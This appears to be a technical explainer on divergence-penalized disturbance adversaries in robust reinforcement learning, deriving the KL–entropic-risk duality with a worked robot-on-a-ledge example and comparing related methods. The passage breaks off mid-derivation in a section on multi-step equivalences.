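# Divergence-penalized disturbance adversaries and soft robustness in reinforcement learning

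## Nominal dynamics, disturbance adversaries and the two ways to limit them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act, guided by a numerical reward. Most trials take place in a simulator or a model fitted to logged data, because trials in the world are slow and can break things. Robust reinforcement learning deals with the differences between the simulator or model and the world. One standard tool is a disturbance adversary, a real or imagined opponent that changes how the environment responds in order to lower the learner's reward. Researchers hope that a policy that performs well against this opponent will also perform well under the unplanned differences it meets after training.

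An adversary with no limits could make every plan fail, so the designer has to restrict it. A hard limit, or budget, stops the adversary from moving the environment more than a fixed distance from the model. A divergence penalty allows any distance but lowers the adversary's score more as the distance grows.

### The decision problem, with a robot in the wind

The mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and action alone. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, in each state. Its value function is the expected total reward from a starting state, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

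$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big].$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1 makes the policy farsighted and the problem harder to solve. The running time of most algorithms scales with $1/(1-\gamma)$, as Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork. In one move it can cross an exposed ledge to the far side, where it collects a reward of 10 and stops. The simulator includes a 10 percent chance that a gust pushes the robot off the ledge, after which it earns nothing. The robot can also reach the far side in three moves by a sheltered path that never fails. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the far side has value 10, a fall has value 0, and the first point on the sheltered path, two moves short of the far side, has value $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$.

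The Bellman equation ties such numbers together. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s'\mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

This gives $0.9 \times (0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0) = 8.1$ for the ledge and $0.9 \times 8.1 = 7.29$ for the sheltered path, so the best policy takes the ledge. The probabilities $\hat p$ in the equation are the nominal dynamics, which are those of the training model or simulator.

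### Why a policy tuned to the simulator fails

The robot's choice of the ledge depends on the assumed 10 percent chance of a gust. If the true chance is above 19 percent, the sheltered path is better, and at 30 percent the ledge is worth only 6.3. The ordinary Bellman equation does not account for how much error in the assumed chance would change the choice.

Real cases can be much worse than this. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) warns that a policy learned in an ideal nominal environment may fail catastrophically after small changes to that environment. A learned model also has to extrapolate at states and actions with little data, and its errors compound over a simulated run (*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, 2026). Optimization makes the problem worse because it favors policies that the model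 overrates. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) calls this the optimizer's curse and demonstrates it in an MDP with 5 states and 3 actions. Lobo and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from 100 observations and optimized policies for the estimated model. These policies consistently earned less on average than the model had predicted.

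The adversarial approach turns planning into a zero-sum game in which the policy maximizes its return and the adversary picks dynamics $p$ to minimize it. The Bellman equation then averages over next states under the worst permitted $p$ instead of the nominal dynamics $\hat p$. Defining which dynamics are permitted requires a measure of distance between $p$ and $\hat p$.

### Measuring the distance with KL divergence

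The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log ratio of the adversary's probabilities to the nominal ones, with the expectation under the adversary's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \ln\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Say the adversary raises the chance of a gust on the ledge from 0.1 to 0.3. The divergence is

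$$0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.9} = 0.330 - 0.176 = 0.154 \text{ nats}.$$

Raising the gust probability to 0.2 gives a divergence of only 0.044 nats, while making the gust certain gives $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. The order of the arguments matters, since swapping the two distributions in the 0.3 case gives 0.116 nats.

If the nominal model gives an outcome zero probability, giving it any positive probability makes the divergence infinite. A KL adversary can therefore make bad outcomes more likely but cannot add outcomes that the nominal model rules out. For example, it cannot make the sheltered path fail, because that path never fails in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out a real way to fail, the adversary cannot produce it. Theorists sometimes impose the same restriction on other divergences. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*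 (2025) does so for a family of them, because learning by interaction could otherwise need exponentially many samples.

### The two problems side by side

The budgeted problem, or robust MDP, is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_{s,a}\,\|\,\hat p_{s,a}) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } s,a,$$

where $p_{s,a}$ is short for the distribution over next states. The penalized robust MDP drops the constraint and adds a charge:

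$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{s_t,a_t}\,\|\,\hat p_{s_t,a_t})\big)\Big].$$

This setup follows *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* by Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), except that they multiply the penalty by a discount factor. Omitting that factor only replaces $\lambda$ by $\lambda/\gamma$. They also show that the budget is a special case in which the penalty is zero inside the permitted set and infinite outside it.

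With a budget of $\varepsilon = 0$, the problem is the ordinary MDP. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the adversary can raise the chance of a gust to about 0.165, but the ledge is still worth about 7.5, so the robot follows the same policy as it would without an adversary. It switches to the sheltered path at about 0.037 nats. At 2.30 nats, the adversary can make the gust certain, and the ledge is worth nothing. If the sheltered path had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fall on its first move, a budget of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats would make that fall certain too. Both routes would then be worth zero, leaving no basis for choosing between them.

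Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, report both failures in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks for the policy and value function. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, policies trained with small budgets could not handle perturbations, and those trained with large budgets were overly conservative. Satheesh et al. attribute the problem with large budgets to severely depressed value estimates, which can slow or destabilize training. They instead raise the budget gradually as the agent improves. They report that returns under perturbation were on average 24.1 percent higher than with fixed or heuristic schedules, which suggests that a single fixed budget is hard to set well.

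Worst-case agents were also overcautious in older experiments that did not have the training difficulties. In *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018) trained agents to balance a pole on a cart and then changed the pole's length. The ordinary agent did well near the training length but lost reward at extreme lengths. The worst-case agent's reward stayed steady, but near the training length it was lower than that of their soft-robust agent, a compromise between the two. When they changed the mass of a pendulum, the ordinary agent's reward dropped suddenly below the worst-case agent's, though the worst-case agent's own solution was suboptimal. Because the pendulum runs varied so much, the comparison uses each agent's best 200-episode average, which may overstate how well all of them performed.

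### The sign of the penalty and its two limits

In the penalized problem, the divergence penalty has a plus sign because the adversary is minimizing the objective, although it can look like a bonus for the policy. Each nat of divergence raises the total that the adversary is trying to lower, so the adversary deviates from the nominal dynamics only where this reduces the policy's return by more than the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ therefore makes the adversary weaker, whereas a larger $\varepsilon$ makes it stronger.

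For the robot on the ledge, the adversary's best reply has a closed form, and the resulting minimum is the entropic risk value, $-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[e^{-V/\lambda}]$. The sheltered path, in its original version that never fails, stays at 7.29 for every $\lambda$.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Chance of a gust the adversary picks | Penalized value of the ledge | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
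| $\infty$ | 0.10 | 8.10 | ledge |
| 20 | 0.15 | 7.87 | ledge |
| 10 | 0.23 | 7.57 | ledge |
| 5 | 0.45 | 6.78 | sheltered path |
| 1 | above 0.99 | 2.07 | sheltered path |
| toward 0 | toward 1 | toward 0 | sheltered path |

As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the penalty for any departure from $\hat p$ exceeds what the adversary can gain, and we recover the nominal problem. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the penalty for making the gust certain, $2.30\lambda$, vanishes, and the adversary forces the worst outcome that has positive probability under the nominal model. It cannot force outcomes with zero nominal probability, because their penalty is infinite for every positive $\lambda$.

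In the row for $\lambda = 10$, the adversary picks a 23 percent chance of a gust, at which the ledge returns 6.91, less than the sheltered path. The robot still takes the ledge because the objective adds the adversary's penalty of 0.66, which brings the ledge's value to 7.57. The penalized value gives a guarantee that weakens as the wind diverges from the simulator's, rather than a forecast of the return under any particular wind. Since 7.57 is the minimum of return plus penalty over all winds, the ledge returns at least $7.57 - 9\,\mathrm{KL}$ under any of them, where KL is that wind's divergence from the simulator's and 9 is $\gamma\lambda$. At a 30 percent chance of a gust, the guaranteed return is 6.19 and the actual return is 6.3. A budget instead guarantees a single minimum return for all winds in the permitted set and nothing for winds outside it.

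### Rectangular limits

Both problems above apply their limit or penalty separately at each state and action, a property called (s,a)-rectangularity. In the example, the adversary can worsen the wind on the ledge without restricting what it can do elsewhere. This assumption makes the problem tractable because the worst case splits into one small minimization per state and action, which a Bellman equation can combine. Lobo and colleagues point out that the robust problem with an arbitrary set of dynamics is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. They use a looser assumption, s-rectangularity, in which the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state can constrain one another. The best policy may then have to randomize, whereas a deterministic policy suffices under (s,a)-rectangularity.

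Rectangularity leads to pessimism because the adversary can choose the worst wind at every spot at once, even where no single weather system could produce that combination. Tang, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*, argue that the resulting policies can be overly conservative when there are many states and actions. They also argue that a penalized adversary may choose unrealistic dynamics if it is free to choose any. Switching from a budget to a penalty therefore does not by itself remove the pessimism. To address this, they build the nominal dynamics from a small number of shared factors and let the adversary disturb only those.

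### Changing probabilities or applying a force

The adversary described so far changes a table of probabilities. Another kind is typically a second learning agent that sees the state and applies a force to the robot, and the designer limits or penalizes the size of the force. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) contrasts the robust MDP with this approach, which goes back to Pinto and colleagues' robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) and often makes training unstable.

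A disturbance can have a small force penalty but a large KL penalty. In a simulator with no randomness, even the lightest push produces a next state that has probability zero under the nominal dynamics, so the KL divergence is infinite. If the simulator has Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a push that shifts the mean of the noise by $f$ has a KL divergence of $f^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats, so a KL penalty is proportional to the squared force. Results about KL penalties carry over to force penalties in this Gaussian case, but need a separate argument in other cases.

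### Names, and the other meaning of "soft-robust"

The penalized problem has several names. *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* (2023) introduced it as the penalized robust MDP, and Zhang and colleagues call it the soft robust MDP. Tang and colleagues list both names, along with "robust φ-regularized MDP", but use robust regularized MDP, or RRMDP. The budgeted problem is called the distributionally robust MDP in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and the constrained robust MDP in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025). Zhang and colleagues use $\beta = 1/\lambda$, so a larger $\beta$ means a stronger adversary.

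"Soft-robust" is the name most likely to mislead, because it has more than one meaning. Zhang and colleagues took it from robust optimization, where it refers to penalizing an adversary's moves. Derman and colleagues use it for maximizing the average return over a probability distribution of plausible models, with no adversary. If half the plausible models give the ledge a 5 percent chance of a gust and half give it 35 percent, their robot plans for 20 percent. Lobo and colleagues maximize a weighted mix of that average and the average over the worst few models, for example the worst 5 percent. Their weight is also called $\lambda$, but it runs from 0 to 1 and a larger value means more caution.

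*Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2020) uses the version of soft robustness that is easiest to confuse with a KL penalty, because both involve the entropic risk formula. The paper takes the expectation over models, whereas a KL penalty on the dynamics leads to an expectation over next states. Its pole-balancing test, in which the dynamics were deterministic but uncertain, shows the difference. An agent averse to random transitions had returns as variable as an ordinary agent's, while an agent averse to model uncertainty cut the variance by more than half. A KL penalty around one deterministic model would not have helped either, because any change the adversary made to the transitions would have incurred an infinite penalty.

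From here on, "soft-robust" means robust to an adversary that pays for its divergence from the nominal dynamics.

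## Proof for one step: a KL penalty gives the entropic risk

The penalized values of the ledge came from a closed formula, the entropic risk value. Its proof needs only the definition of KL divergence and a few lines of algebra. Fix one state and one action, and let $V(s')$ be the value of the next state $s'$. The claim is that

$$\min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p}[V] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\Big\} = -\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big].$$

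The identity replaces the search over every probability distribution on the next states, on the left side, with a single average under the nominal dynamics on the right, which a simulator can provide. In probability theory it is called the Gibbs or Donsker–Varadhan variational formula.

### The derivation

Write $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[e^{-V/\lambda}]$ and define a new distribution

$$q(s') = \frac{\hat p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}}{Z}.$$

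Dividing by $Z$ makes the new probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for $V$ gives

$$V(s') = -\lambda \ln\frac{q(s')}{\hat p(s')} - \lambda \ln Z.$$

Now let $p$ be any distribution the adversary might choose. Any $p$ with an infinite penalty cannot be the minimizer. For every other $p$, substitute the expression for $V$ into the adversary's objective:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_p[V] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)
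&= \sum_{s'} p(s')\Big[-\lambda\ln\frac{q(s')}{\hat p(s')} - \lambda\ln Z + \lambda\ln\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\Big]\\
&= \lambda\sum_{s'} p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{q(s')} - \lambda\ln Z\\
&= \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \lambda\ln Z.
\end{aligned}$$

The nominal probabilities cancel between the first line and the second. The term $-\lambda\ln Z$ does not depend on $p$, so the adversary only has to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. Since $\ln x \le x-1$, the sum $\sum p\ln(q/p)$ is at most $\sum (q-p)$ over the outcomes with $p>0$, which is at most zero. The KL divergence is the negative of the first sum, so it is never negative, and it equals zero only when $p = q$. The minimum is therefore $-\lambda\ln Z$, and only $q$ attains it.

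The change from $\hat p$ to $q$ is exponential tilting. It multiplies the odds of a bad outcome against a good one by $e^{\Delta V/\lambda}$, where $\Delta V$ is the good outcome's value minus the bad one's, so outcomes of equal value keep their relative odds. Since $\lambda$ is the penalty per nat of KL divergence, it has the units of the reward, and its effect depends on its size relative to the differences in $V$.

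### The ledge with numbers

The ledge's return is either 10 or 0, with a mean of 9 and a variance of 9. At $\lambda = 5$, tilting multiplies the odds of a fall by $e^{2} \approx 7.39$, from 1/9 to about 0.82, which raises the probability of a fall from 0.1 to 0.451.

| $\lambda$ | Tilted probability of the bad outcome | Entropic risk value | Mean minus variance over $2\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
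| 20 | 0.155 | 8.74 | 8.78 |
| 5 | 0.451 | 7.53 | 8.10 |
| 2 | 0.943 | 4.49 | 6.75 |

The row for $\lambda = 5$ can be checked without the formula. Under the tilted probabilities the mean is $0.549 \times 10 = 5.49$. The divergence is

$$0.451\ln\frac{0.451}{0.1} + 0.549\ln\frac{0.549}{0.9} = 0.679 - 0.271 = 0.408 \text{ nats},$$

which costs the adversary $5 \times 0.408 = 2.04$. The sum is 7.53, as in the table. Multiplying by the discount factor of 0.9 gives 6.78, the penalized value of the ledge at that weight.

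The last column is an approximation for small risks. Expanding the exponential and the logarithm in powers of $1/\lambda$ gives

$$-\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[e^{-V/\lambda}] = \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[V] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(V)}{2\lambda} + \frac{\mu_3}{6\lambda^2} - \dots,$$

where $\mu_3$ is the third central moment, which is negative when the bad outcomes are rare and severe. When $\lambda$ is large compared with the spread of $V$, a KL adversary acts like a charge on variance. On the ledge $\mu_3 = -72$. At $\lambda = 20$ this term subtracts another 0.03, and the approximation is already close without it. At $\lambda = 2$ the variance formula misses more than 2 of the 4.5 points that the adversary takes off the mean. If $V$ has a normal distribution under the nominal dynamics, all terms after the variance vanish and the two-term formula is exact for every $\lambda$.

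A cruder bound works better when $\lambda$ is small. The adversary can always leave the dynamics alone, which yields 9, or make the fall certain, which yields $0 + \lambda\ln 10 = 2.30\lambda$. The entropic risk value is at most the smaller of the two. At $\lambda = 2$ the bound is 4.61 and the exact value is 4.49. The two bounds cross at $\lambda \approx 3.9$. Around this point, as $\lambda$ decreases, the adversary goes from slightly raising the probability of a fall to making a fall likely.

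### Every convex risk measure has a matching penalty

The KL formula is one case of a general correspondence between risk aversion and penalized adversaries. Financial mathematicians developed this correspondence to decide how much capital a bank should hold against a risky position. A convex risk measure $\sigma$ assigns a number to each uncertain outcome $V$ and satisfies three conditions. First, if one outcome is at least as good as another in every scenario, its risk is no higher. Second, adding a sure amount $m$ to an outcome lowers its risk by exactly $m$. Third, the risk of a weighted average of two outcomes is at most the same weighted average of their risks, so the measure does not penalize diversification.

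Zhang and colleagues credit the central theorem to Föllmer and Schied (2002). For a finite set of outcomes, $\sigma$ is a convex risk measure if and only if some penalty function $D$ satisfies

$$-\sigma(V) = \min_{p}\big\{\mathbb{E}_p[V] + D(p)\big\}.$$

An evaluation therefore obeys the three conditions exactly when it is the value of a game against some penalized adversary. With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem also requires a continuity condition, which Föllmer and Knispel's *Convex Risk Measures* sets out for several classes of positions. The paper describes the distributions $p$ as plausible models, taken "more or less seriously" depending on the penalty. The theorem does not determine which penalty suits a given robot or guarantee a simple formula for the minimum.

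The penalty can be recovered from the risk measure through

$$D(p) = \sup_V\big\{-\sigma(V) - \mathbb{E}_p[V]\big\}.$$

For the entropic risk, this gives $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$. The supremum occurs at $V = -\lambda\ln(p/\hat p)$, the value function whose tilted distribution is $p$.

A hard budget, whose penalty is either zero or infinite, gives what Föllmer and Knispel call a coherent risk measure, so doubling every payoff doubles the risk. A KL penalty lacks that property. At $\lambda = 5$ the ledge's gamble is worth 7.53. Doubling its payoffs to 20 and 0 raises the value only to 10.75, rather than 15.06, unless $\lambda$ is doubled too. Rescaling the rewards can therefore change the optimal policy under a fixed penalty weight, but not under a fixed budget.

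Two independent gambles on 10 or 0 are together worth 15.06, because the entropic risk adds up over independent outcomes. The adversary incurs a separate penalty for tilting each one. Föllmer and Knispel point out that this is unwelcome for a bank, because the capital charge per position stays above the expected loss however many independent positions the bank holds. They also cite a theorem of de Finetti that, apart from the plain mean, the entropic risk values are the only ones in this framework that equal the sure amount an agent with a fixed utility function would accept in exchange for the gamble.

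### Chi-square and total-variation penalties

Other divergences lead to other averages. The general recipe, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* uses for its learning algorithm, covers the family of f-divergences, $D_f(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[f(p/\hat p)]$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. It replaces the search over distributions by a search over one number:

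$$\min_p\big\{\mathbb{E}_p[V] + \lambda D_f(p\,\|\,\hat p)\big\} = \sup_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\eta - V}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $f^*(t) = \sup_x\{tx - f(x)\}$ is the convex conjugate of $f$, and $\eta$ is the multiplier that makes the adversary's probabilities sum to one. For KL divergence, $f(x) = x\ln x$ and $f^*(t) = e^{t-1}$. Setting the derivative in $\eta$ to zero gives $\eta = \lambda - \lambda\ln Z$, and substituting this value back gives $-\lambda\ln Z$ again.

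Tang and colleagues work out two more cases. The chi-square divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[(p/\hat p - 1)^2]$, gives

$$\sup_{\alpha}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[\min(V,\alpha)] - \frac{1}{4\lambda}\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}[\min(V,\alpha)]\Big\},$$

with the cap $\alpha$ between the smallest and largest values of $V$. Unless $\lambda$ is small the cap has no effect, and the result is exactly the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, gives the mean of a capped value:

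$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[\min(V,\ V_{\min}+\lambda)\big].$$

| $\lambda$ | KL: value (chance of a fall) | Chi-square: value (chance of a fall) | Total variation: value (chance of a fall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.74 (0.155) | 8.89 (0.123) | 9.00 (0.100) |
| 5 | 7.53 (0.451) | 8.55 (0.190) | 4.50 (1.000) |
| 2 | 4.49 (0.943) | 7.88 (0.325) | 1.80 (1.000) |

The same $\lambda$ gives penalties of different strengths in different columns. For small changes in the dynamics, chi-square is about twice the KL divergence, so its $\lambda$ should be half as large for a fair comparison. The adversaries also respond differently as $\lambda$ changes. Each unit of probability that the total-variation adversary moves from 10 to 0 lowers the expected value by 10 and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so the adversary moves all the probability when $\lambda$ is below 10 and none when it is above 10. The chi-square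 adversary raises the chance of a fall by an amount proportional to $1/\lambda$, until the fall is certain at $\lambda = 0.5$.

In Tang and colleagues' total-variation formula, $V_{\min}$ is the minimum over all states, including those that the nominal model never reaches from the current state. If some state elsewhere is worth 0, a move that always leads to a state worth 8.1 under the nominal model is worth only 5 at $\lambda = 5$. A total-variation adversary can therefore make the sheltered path fail, which a KL adversary cannot do. *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* rules this out by defining every f-divergence as infinite when the adversary leaves the nominal support.

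KL is popular in large part because it is easy to compute. KL and total variation give closed forms, while chi-square requires a search over $\alpha$ at each update. Tang and colleagues' linear setting requires a separate search for each feature.

### Entropy bonuses on the policy are a different penalty

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already contain a term like the one above. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning rewards the policy for keeping its actions random, which amounts to penalizing its KL divergence from a uniform policy. The same convex duality applies here to the distribution over actions, and the adversary it produces changes rewards. The duality therefore does not by itself show that these algorithms are robust to changed dynamics.

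Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work this out for a policy $\pi$ that pays for its divergence from a reference policy $\pi_0$. With a price of $\tau$ per nat, the one-step version is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\Delta/\tau}\big]\le 1.$$

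The adversary subtracts $\Delta(a)$ from the reward of each action $a$. Its best choice is $\Delta = \tau\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$, which lowers the reward of actions that are more likely under the policy $\pi$ than under the reference $\pi_0$ and raises the reward of the others.

For the robot at the fork, let the rewards be the two nominal action values, 8.1 for the ledge and 7.29 for the sheltered path. With a uniform reference and $\tau = 1$, the best policy takes the ledge 69 percent of the time, and its regularized value is 7.77. The adversary lowers the ledge's reward by 0.33 and raises the sheltered path's by 0.48, so both are worth 7.77 and the robot has no reason to prefer either. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that this indifference holds in general for the optimal regularized policy.

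The guarantee of 7.77 does not cover a stronger wind, which lowers the ledge's reward and leaves the sheltered path's reward unchanged. Any such change breaks the constraint, because the average of $e^{\Delta}$ then exceeds 1. At a 30 percent chance of a gust, the randomized policy earns 6.60 on average. A KL penalty on the dynamics with $\lambda = 5$ selects the sheltered path, which earns 7.29.

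Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, do obtain a result for dynamics, but it is an inequality. Let $J(\pi; p, r)$ be the expected sum of reward and policy entropy over $T$ steps. For positive rewards and nominal dynamics of finite entropy, they prove that

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P} J(\pi; p, r) \ \ge\ \exp\big(J(\pi;\hat p,\bar r) + \ln T\big), \qquad \bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\ln r + \mathcal{H}[s'\mid s,a],$$

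where $\mathcal{H}[s'\mid s,a]$ is the entropy of the next state. The algorithm has to train on the pessimistic reward $\bar r$ to gain robustness for the reward $r$. Computing $\bar r$ takes some knowledge of the dynamics, except where the noise is the same everywhere and the entropy term is a constant. And a policy that maximizes a lower bound need not come close to the best robust policy.

The permitted set $\mathcal P$ also differs from a KL neighborhood. Eysenbach and Levine's divergence grows with the ratio $\hat p/p$, so it rises sharply when the adversary suppresses transitions that were likely in training, but adding new transitions does not increase it. This fits their illustration, in which an agent learned to push a puck to a goal and then met an obstacle absent from training. The maximum entropy policy, which had learned many routes, often got around the obstacle, while the ordinary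 policy almost always hit it. They find such robustness only at fairly large entropy coefficients.

Eysenbach and Levine's plots suggest that maximum entropy training is not robust to the reward it trains on, and that a stronger entropy bonus may reduce robustness. Brekelmans and colleagues reach the opposite conclusions by measuring divergence from a reference policy instead of raw entropy. With a uniform reference policy, the two objectives differ only by a constant, the logarithm of the number of actions. This constant does not change the best policy, but it does change which rewards the policy is considered robust to.

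### What the one-step proof assumes

The proof takes $V$ as given. In a decision problem, $V$ itself depends on the policy and on what the adversary does at later steps, and the policy's estimate of it may be wrong. The conditions on a convex risk measure guarantee that if no estimate is off by more than $\delta$, the entropic risk value isn't either. The effect of a small error in $V(s')$ is proportional to the tilted probability of $s'$, so errors about bad states matter most. If the robot overestimates the value of a fall by one point, the ordinary mean rises by 0.10, while the entropic risk value at $\lambda = 5$ rises by 0.43. A competent policy also seldom visits bad states, which leaves little data for estimating their values.

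The proof also assumes exact minimization. In practice an adversary is often a neural network or a reweighting of a few samples, and it finds some $p$ other than $q$. The last line of the derivation gives the resulting error as $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is never negative, so a weak adversary always makes the policy look more robust than it is. If the adversary at $\lambda = 5$ finds a 30 percent chance of a fall instead of 45 percent, the ledge's next state appears to be worth 7.77 rather than 7.53.

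Sampling from the tilted distribution would avoid the search, but *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* points out that a simulator that runs only the nominal dynamics cannot do this directly. Its method draws $m$ next states from the training models and reweights them exponentially. The paper warns against taking the worst of the $m$ samples, because putting all the weight on one of $m$ equally likely outcomes already gives a KL divergence of $\ln m$ nats. Reweighting can also be inaccurate when $m$ is small. Ten draws on the ledge contain no fall 35 percent of the time, and the estimate is then 10, above even the nominal mean.

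Tilting reweights the simulator's probabilities, so it cannot make an impossible outcome possible, and a very rare outcome may still have little effect on the value. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, a fall is worth 0 and a success is worth 10. If the simulator gives the fall one chance in a thousand, the entropic risk value is 6.86. If it gives the fall one chance in a million, the value is 9.98, and the robot behaves almost as if the fall could not happen.

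## Proof over many steps: exponential utility, discounting and whole trajectories

The adversary is penalized at every step of an episode. Without a discount factor, these penalties add up to a single KL divergence between two distributions over trajectories, so the one-step formula applies to the whole episode. With a discount factor, there are two ways to apply the entropic risk, and they can lead to different policies.

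### Penalties at each step add up to one penalty on trajectories

A trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$ is the record of one episode. Its probability is the product of the probability of the initial state, the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Let $P$ be the distribution of trajectories under the adversary's dynamics $p$, and $\hat P$ the distribution under the nominal dynamics. The initial state and the policy contribute the same factors to both, so these factors cancel from the ratio:

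$$\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{\hat P(\tau)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ln\frac{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\hat p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

Taking the expectation under $P$ turns each term on the right into a one-step KL divergence. The result is the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P) = \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathrm{KL}(p_{s_t,a_t}\,\|\,\hat p_{s_t,a_t})\Big].$$

An adversary that pays $\lambda$ per nat at each step therefore pays $\lambda$ per nat for changing the distribution of whole trajectories. Now apply the one-step formula with the trajectory as the outcome and its total reward $R(\tau)$ as the value. For a deterministic policy and a fixed initial state,

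$$\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_P\Big[R + \lambda\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_{s_t,a_t}\,\|\,\hat p_{s_t,a_t})\Big] = -\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{-R/\lambda}\big].$$

Maximizing the right side over policies is the same as minimizing $\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[e^{C/\lambda}]$, where $C=-R$ is the total cost. A planner who trusts the simulator but weighs total cost exponentially therefore chooses the same policy as one who faces a KL-penalized adversary.

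The minimizing distribution is $\hat P(\tau)\,e^{-R(\tau)/\lambda}$, rescaled to sum to one. At step $t$, it multiplies each nominal transition probability by $e^{-V_{t+1}(s')/\lambda}$ and renormalizes, where $V_{t+1}(s')$ is the entropic value of the rewards still to come. Rewards already collected are the same for every possible next state, so they cancel. The adversary's choice therefore depends only on the current state, the action and the time.

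Suppose the robot must cross two ledges in a row to collect its reward of 10, with a 10 percent chance of a gust on each and no discounting. The nominal chance of success is 0.81. At $\lambda=5$ the trajectory formula gives $-5\ln(0.81\,e^{-2}+0.19) = 6.03$. Working backward gives the same number. The entropic value in front of the second ledge is 7.53, and a 90 percent chance of getting 7.53 instead of 0 has an entropic value of 6.03.

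The adversary raises the chance of a gust to 0.33 on the first ledge and 0.45 on the second, where a fall loses more. The divergences are 0.20 and 0.41 nats, respectively. The robot reaches the second ledge only two times in three under the adversary's dynamics, so the expected total divergence is about 0.47 nats. Computing the divergence directly from the probabilities of the three possible trajectories gives the same value.

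The restriction to deterministic policies matters because the exponential criterion counts randomness in the policy's choice of action as risk. If the policy is stochastic, the matching adversary can change the action probabilities as well as the disturbance, whereas the adversary in the penalized problem can change only the disturbance.

### Osogami's two equivalences

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proves the equivalence for problems with a finite number of steps, no discount factor and costs in place of rewards. The first version assumes that the state and action fix the cost of each step. The adversary can choose any transition probabilities within the nominal support. Minimizing $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta C}]$ for some $\theta>0$ is then equivalent to

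$$\min_\pi\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_i C_i - \frac{1}{\theta}\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(p_{s_i,a_i}\,\|\,\hat p_{s_i,a_i})\Big],$$

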